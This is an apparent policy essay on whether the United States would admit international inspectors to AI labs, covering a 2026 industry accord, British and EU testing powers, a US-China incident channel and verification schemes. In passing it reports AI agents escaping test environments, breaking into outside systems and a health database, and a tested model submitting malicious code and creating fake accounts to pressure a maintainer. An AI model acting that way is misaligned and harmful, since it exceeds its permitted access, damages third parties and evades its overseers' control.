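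The September accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia then signed the short accord at the White House. Microsoft, which had signed a government testing agreement in May, did not sign.

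The document sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
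4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In the language of international agreements, it resembles a political commitment.

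The signatories seem to disagree with the White House about whether more needs to be done. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's text allows for the possibility that its measures will become law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

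The companies had set no deadlines in September, but they agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, with the companies saying they "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January, according to a White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

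The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because the companies may hire auditors a month before they have agreed on the audit standards. Stan (2026) also points out, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, meet every deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later.

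Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the larger gap is that nobody has defined an independent auditor. A company could therefore pay a firm to judge controls that the firm helped design. It could also agree to a narrow audit that left out the biggest risks, and customers might mistake a good report for approval of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and a clear statement in each report of what the auditor left out. The gap is real, though her firm sells audits of this kind and would probably gain from stricter rules.

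For international inspections of chemical plants, the OPCW chooses which plants to visit and sends its own staff. Under the accord, by contrast, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Public companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, but the law sets standards for those accountants and punishes them for breaking the rules.

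To check whether controls work, an auditor will need records and probably some access to the model. Each contract will determine whether the auditor can also walk around a data centre or interview engineers. Depending on those terms, an auditor might see more than any government tester does, or only what the company has prepared.

Trump justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Donald Mahley argued similarly in 2001 that biology was too difficult to inspect, but Trump's argument is less convincing because his own Commerce Department had already completed more than 40 evaluations when he spoke. His point is stronger if he meant that outsiders struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does, though the companies' own researchers struggle with that too.

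### British testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, is the foreign organisation with the best-documented access to American models. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on two OpenAI models. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses and had the models try to break into it. Both succeeded in every run they completed, though OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk.

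The companies take part by agreement. Microsoft signed with the British institute and the American centre on the same day, and the newsletter Superintelligence reports that the British agreement was deliberately broader. The known tests give the British institute access to models. Distance usually limits what British authorities can do, but it limits them less with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, where they can use British law.

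Foreign testers who remove a model's safeguards can cause an accident as well as discover a danger. Chemical inspections carry less of this risk, since an OPCW inspector might take a trade secret but is unlikely to release a nerve agent. In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

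American officials have not explained in detail why they accept British testing, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Britain is a close ally, and its institute has worked with the American centre since 2024. The institute claims no authority over American companies, which can stop cooperating, and its findings help them and the American government as much as the British government. Testing also exposes fewer secrets than a visit would, because a tester can learn a great deal about a model without seeing its weights or the methods used to build it.

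Washington could probably also end the arrangement. In June it used export controls to make a company withdraw its models altogether, and it might use them to keep a model from a foreign tester. Britain's access therefore depends on the continued consent of both the company and the American government, and is much weaker than the right the chemical treaty gives the OPCW.

### The European Union's powers

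The European Union can demand access to American AI models without the US government's permission. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. The European Commission may require documents from the company. It may also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU. For these evaluations, it can request access through the model's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including source code.

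A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act gives European officials no right to enter a building in California. They rely on American companies wanting European customers, so a company willing to give up those customers could avoid the rules.

This lets the EU compel access to models and records without a treaty, a Senate vote or an American statute. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so there are at most four months of experience to judge it by.

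The Trump administration had objected to this kind of regulation well before then. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration complained that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over those efforts. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration would rather set the world's standards by exporting American technology.

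### The American position on international control

American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control" on AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes the speech. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the aim as "real AI sovereignty".

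In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised his government would watch the technology closely through the Justice Department. A year earlier he had offered the assembly an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, so he does not oppose all verification.

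The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Two incidents had given other governments new reasons to worry. A UN scientific panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts both incidents and quotes Kratsios's reply to the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

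Kratsios's wording in 2026 leaves room for talks, and none of these statements mentions inspections. "Global governance" could mean anything from a UN agency that licenses models to a shared form for reporting accidents. But it would be hard to argue that an international inspectorate with a right to enter American laboratories is not global governance.

The language is close to sovereigntism, since the officials object more to who would be in charge than to what outsiders might see. They may be wrong to reject international oversight, but so far these statements include no request for inspectors in Chinese or European laboratories either. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States wanted other countries to accept chemical weapons inspections that it resisted at home.

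### The channel with China

Three days after the General Assembly speech, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some observers compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both governments announced the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

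Neither government's announcement provides for inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington might report it through the channel, but Chinese officials would have no right to examine the model or the company's logs. Each government would have to trust the other's account of an incident.

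Reporting an incident is more like making a declaration than allowing an inspection, and a declaration is worth less when nobody can check it. Still, the agreement shows that Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" does not cover a direct arrangement with a rival that leaves each side in control of its own laboratories.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had made a similar proposal at the General Assembly in September, shortly before Trump spoke, so Trump's speech already gives a fair idea of the American view.

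A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken anything it disliked. But Burnham has not defined "independent checks", and if they meant only the kind of testing that Britain's institute already does, American companies would have to accept very little new.

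Some American AI companies have been more willing than their government to promise outside testing. On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that joined France, Canada and four other countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when a test is appropriate and who carries it out.

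## What does the record predict for international inspectors at American AI labs?

The United States is unlikely to let international inspectors into its AI labs in the next few years. If it did, the record suggests it would keep them out of military sites, forbid them to take data out of the country, and start the inspections late.

American officials already reject "global governance" of AI, and in 2001 the United States turned down biological inspections that it thought would expose secrets and catch few cheats. A global inspectorate has perhaps a 5% chance of having a binding right to enter American labs by the end of 2030. A reciprocal arrangement with China might have a 10% chance. These percentages, like the others in this section, are rough judgements.

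### What inspectors would need to see

What inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement limits. The simplest limit is on the computing used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

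The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For any run above 10²², the company would have to submit its training code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply well beyond the largest labs.

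If the agreement limits what a model can do, inspectors have to test the model and confirm that it is the one the company uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that checking most rules requires establishing what models, data and code a company used and then testing them. They describe six ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These could start fairly soon, but a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

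A ban on certain research would be the hardest to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that companies could have developed around half of the innovations in two well-known models with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. His 28 candidate mechanisms therefore include interviews with researchers, international search warrants and full-time auditors inside the labs. The auditors have an American precedent in the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at nuclear power plants since 1978, but those inspectors work for the American government.

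Some of this is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, judged that nobody could yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their scheme works roughly like this:

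1. Equipment in the data centre calculates a short code from the data it handles. The code commits the company to that data without revealing it.
2. The company later sends the data itself, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, then run the other country's secret tests on it.
4. Only the results come out.

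People would still have to inspect the hardware at both places, because tampering with it would defeat the scheme. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would need to see more for themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. An American official would prefer the opposite order, since the earliest inspections would be the most intrusive.

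### Six predictions

The table covers the first five predictions and assumes that Washington has already agreed to inspections.

| Prediction | Past case | Global inspectorate | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and classified work is off limits | The IAEA exclusion | 95% | 90% |
| The President may refuse an inspection | Section 307 | 75% | 35% |
| No weights or raw logs leave the country | The chemical sample ban | 90% | 85% |
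| Inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses entry | The 1998 chemical weapons law | 90% | 90% |
| Inspections start at least a year late | The chemical industry declaration | 75% | 35% |

The safest prediction is that the United States would exclude military sites from inspection. It kept a military exclusion in its Additional Protocol, and even the missile treaties limited inspectors to listed sites. A deal with China would probably protect military work by not listing the sites where it is done.

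The President's right of refusal depends more on the type of agreement. Congress added section 307 to a treaty under which almost any government could demand to see almost any American site. It would have even more reason to insist on a right of refusal if inspections began automatically. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study for Uppsala University, recommends this because governments rarely accuse a country with a powerful protector. Under its proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation. That would fix a weakness of the chemical treaty, but it would also remove the embarrassment that now discourages other countries from challenging the United States.

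If the United States refused an inspection under a deal with China, it would give China a reason to refuse one too. The United States might not need a domestic right to refuse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a council of the two countries must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block one.

The ban on removing data follows closely from the ban on sending chemical samples abroad. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, but it also requires the host country to give the new agency copies of a partly or fully trained model on request. The Senate would not let chemical samples leave the country, so it would almost certainly strike out this requirement.

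A ban on exporting weights would also complicate the Oxford scheme. An American company could not send its weights, even encrypted, to a neutral data centre in Switzerland without an exception to the ban. China would presumably object to sending its weights to a data centre in the United States. The two countries might need a jointly guarded data centre in each country, and each government would have to trust the one in its rival's territory.

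If a company refuses entry, inspectors would almost certainly need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment probably requires one whatever the treaty provides. The main uncertainty is whether Congress would pass a statute or the government would rely on companies' consent.

Delay would do more harm with AI than it did with chemicals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A three-year delay, like the one before inspectors first visited an American commercial chemical plant, could last through six generations of models. The estimate for China is lower because the missile inspections started quickly, with Soviet inspectors in Utah seven months after the two leaders signed the treaty.

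The sixth prediction, made with about 70% confidence, is that Washington would accept reciprocal inspections with China more easily than a global inspectorate. The missile treaties and the rejected biological protocol are the main evidence. Under a reciprocal deal, the United States could send its own inspectors into Chinese data centres and retaliate at once if China mistreated them.

The Uppsala data fit this prediction but do not prove it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data but counts 31 agreements. It reports that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. In the multilateral treaties, an international body did the inspecting 47% of the time. So a deal between Washington and Beijing would very likely use American and Chinese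 inspectors. But the data include only treaties that governments concluded, so they cannot show how many countries rejected an inspectorate, as the United States did in 2001.

The best reason to doubt the prediction is that American officials suspect China, more than any other country, of wanting to steal American AI. By contrast, the Soviet inspectors at Magna could make little use of what they saw. A global agency might let the United States reject individual Chinese inspectors, as the IAEA does, but a reciprocal deal with China could hardly work without them. The Russian visit to Pfizer was also reciprocal, and it turned the drug industry against inspections for years.

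### A hypothetical inspection

Suppose the United States has joined a global treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and that Congress has attached all the limits in the table. A data centre in Texas has five halls. A commercial AI lab rents four, which together draw 80 megawatts. The Pentagon uses the fifth, which draws 20 megawatts, for classified work. The international agency picks the site at random from a list of large data centres and asks to see all of it.

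The request goes first to the State Department, which consults the agencies with secrets at stake. The Pentagon has never declared the fifth hall, which it uses, just as the Energy Department leaves warhead work out of its declarations to the IAEA. It now invokes the exclusion to keep inspectors out of the hall and does not have to explain why. The President could refuse the whole visit, but his advisers would probably tell him not to, because a refusal would look like an admission of guilt and closing the fifth hall to inspectors protects it well enough. The advice might change if the Pentagon also rented spare computers in the lab's other halls, since a rack of chips looks much the same whoever is using it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews an argument that future inspections will depend on better technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

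Suppose the company that owns the building consents to an international inspection, but the lab refuses because it wants to protect its training methods. The Commerce Department would ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant and show that it chose the site by lot. The judge would grant the warrant and list the halls and records that inspectors may see, which would not include customers' files. If another government had instead accused the lab of secret training, the judge would require probable cause, and an unexplained rise in the site's power use might not be enough.

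Inside, American escorts stay with the inspectors, and lab staff have logged off their screens. The inspectors count the racks, compare the total with the declaration, and check the monitoring devices on a random sample of racks for tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to this kind of check to protect trade secrets. The door to the fifth hall is closed, so the inspectors ask to put a meter on the hall's power cable. The Pentagon objects that a continuous reading would show when the hall is busy, but agrees to provide a monthly total.

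The inspectors read the training logs on one of the lab's computers. They leave with their notes, chip counts and a set of codes calculated from the data that has entered and left the four halls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how such codes could work. A device records a code and a time for all the traffic on the data centre's outside connection, and the company must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. The method works in Texas only if the Pentagon's hall has a separate connection. Congress might object to exporting even the codes, though they would be useless to a thief.

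The inspectors could therefore establish how many chips the commercial lab had and whether its monitoring devices were intact. If the codes matched, they would also know that the lab had probably not used the halls for a secret training run. They could calculate an upper limit on the computing in the fifth hall if they trusted the Pentagon's figure for its power use.

That limit is far too high. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days, and newer chips would reach it sooner.

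The military exclusion would therefore weaken an AI treaty much more than it weakens IAEA inspections, which are not meant to limit American weapons work. A treaty that limited AI training for every member would have to limit the Pentagon's too, and other countries would want the same exclusion for their own armed forces.

Harack and colleagues offer two partial remedies. Governments could avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, which would make commercial sites easier to inspect but would not open military ones. They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors would check before the military moved them to secret locations under continuous electronic monitoring. Inspectors could then track some of what the chips did without knowing where they were. The Pentagon would still have to accept a foreign-approved device on its most secret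 computers, and there is no sign in the record that it would.

### Why AI might be different

A prediction based on this record could be too pessimistic, because AI inspections could in some ways be more like the missile inspections that the United States accepted than the biological inspections it rejected.

The largest training runs need enormous data centres, and there are few of those. If inspectors visited only the biggest, every American host would know in advance that it was on the list and could prepare, as Hercules did in Utah. But hosts may not keep this advantage. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic test, that companies will learn to spread training over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to visit those sites too.

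Remote checks could also reveal less than a visit. In the Uppsala data, international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI agency to rely mainly on remote monitoring and to send people when something looks wrong. A network device that reported only whether a training run was within the limit would be the nearest equivalent of the fixed rod at Magna, which showed the Soviets only whether a load was big enough to inspect.

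These devices have their own problems. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and build devices that sit outside the chip within several months, but that new features inside chips would take years. A rival could not confirm what a finished advanced chip contains without destroying it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that a company could fake even a simple video tour by replacing the live picture with a computer-generated one of a compliant facility.

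*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Missile inspectors compared physical measurements with objective standards, but no comparable test can detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a good argument against a treaty that limits dangerous behaviour, but it matters less for one that limits computing, which inspectors can estimate from chips and power meters. The United States would probably find a limit on computing easier to accept, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

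Another hopeful sign is that American labs are proposing limits themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as a way to keep people in charge. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

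OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his company's figures. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomes the idea of shared measures but says perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the score does not cover.

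Inspectors would like perplexity because it is a single number. But Kaplan's objections would matter more in a treaty than in a voluntary scheme, since a government has more reason to manipulate the score than a company that chose to adopt it. To check a score, inspectors would also need access to the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

These exchanges show that two leading labs will give up some secrecy for safety, but neither has offered to admit foreign inspectors. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each lab would adopt the limits individually. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), OpenAI asked for international standards, common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. The chemical industry went further and supported inspections of its own plants, but Congress still passed section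 307 and the sample ban. Support from the labs would make a treaty more likely but might not make it stricter.

Finally, Americans may come to see AI as a greater danger than nerve gas or germs. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. An AI disaster might have the same effect, and a President who feared losing control of AI might care more about seeing inside Chinese labs than about keeping American ones secret.

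But AI is also far more useful than those weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint was easier with chemical and biological weapons because they had limited strategic value and armies had substitutes for them. AI promises both military power and economic growth, so a country that stopped developing it would give up more, and its rivals would have more reason to cheat. The greater danger of AI makes inspections more valuable to Washington, but its usefulness makes the agreements behind them harder to reach, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

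### Secrets that can be copied in full

An AI lab's secrets are unusually easy to steal completely. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can run it the same day on suitable chips, whereas a chemical inspector who remembers a plant's layout would still have to build the plant. The closest past case is the drug company's engineered microbe.

Model weights would be easier to protect from inspectors than training methods. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so no inspector could memorise them, and a search for storage devices at the door would be fairly effective. But a researcher might explain a valuable training trick in two sentences, and an inspector skilled enough to understand the training code could learn the trick and remember it.

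Those inspectors would also have tempting job offers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI agency would have to compete with the labs for staff, and some inspectors would leave to work for competitors of the companies they had inspected. Scher suggests having an AI review the code instead and report only violations, though he adds that inspectors would need to know that nobody had tricked the AI and that it was not sabotaging the checks itself.

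The predictions also rest on only four main cases, which differ so much that almost any AI agreement would resemble one in some respects and another in others. The prediction of a military exclusion is fairly secure because chemical, nuclear and missile inspections all protected military secrets in some form. The prediction of a presidential right of refusal depends largely on a single provision, section 307.
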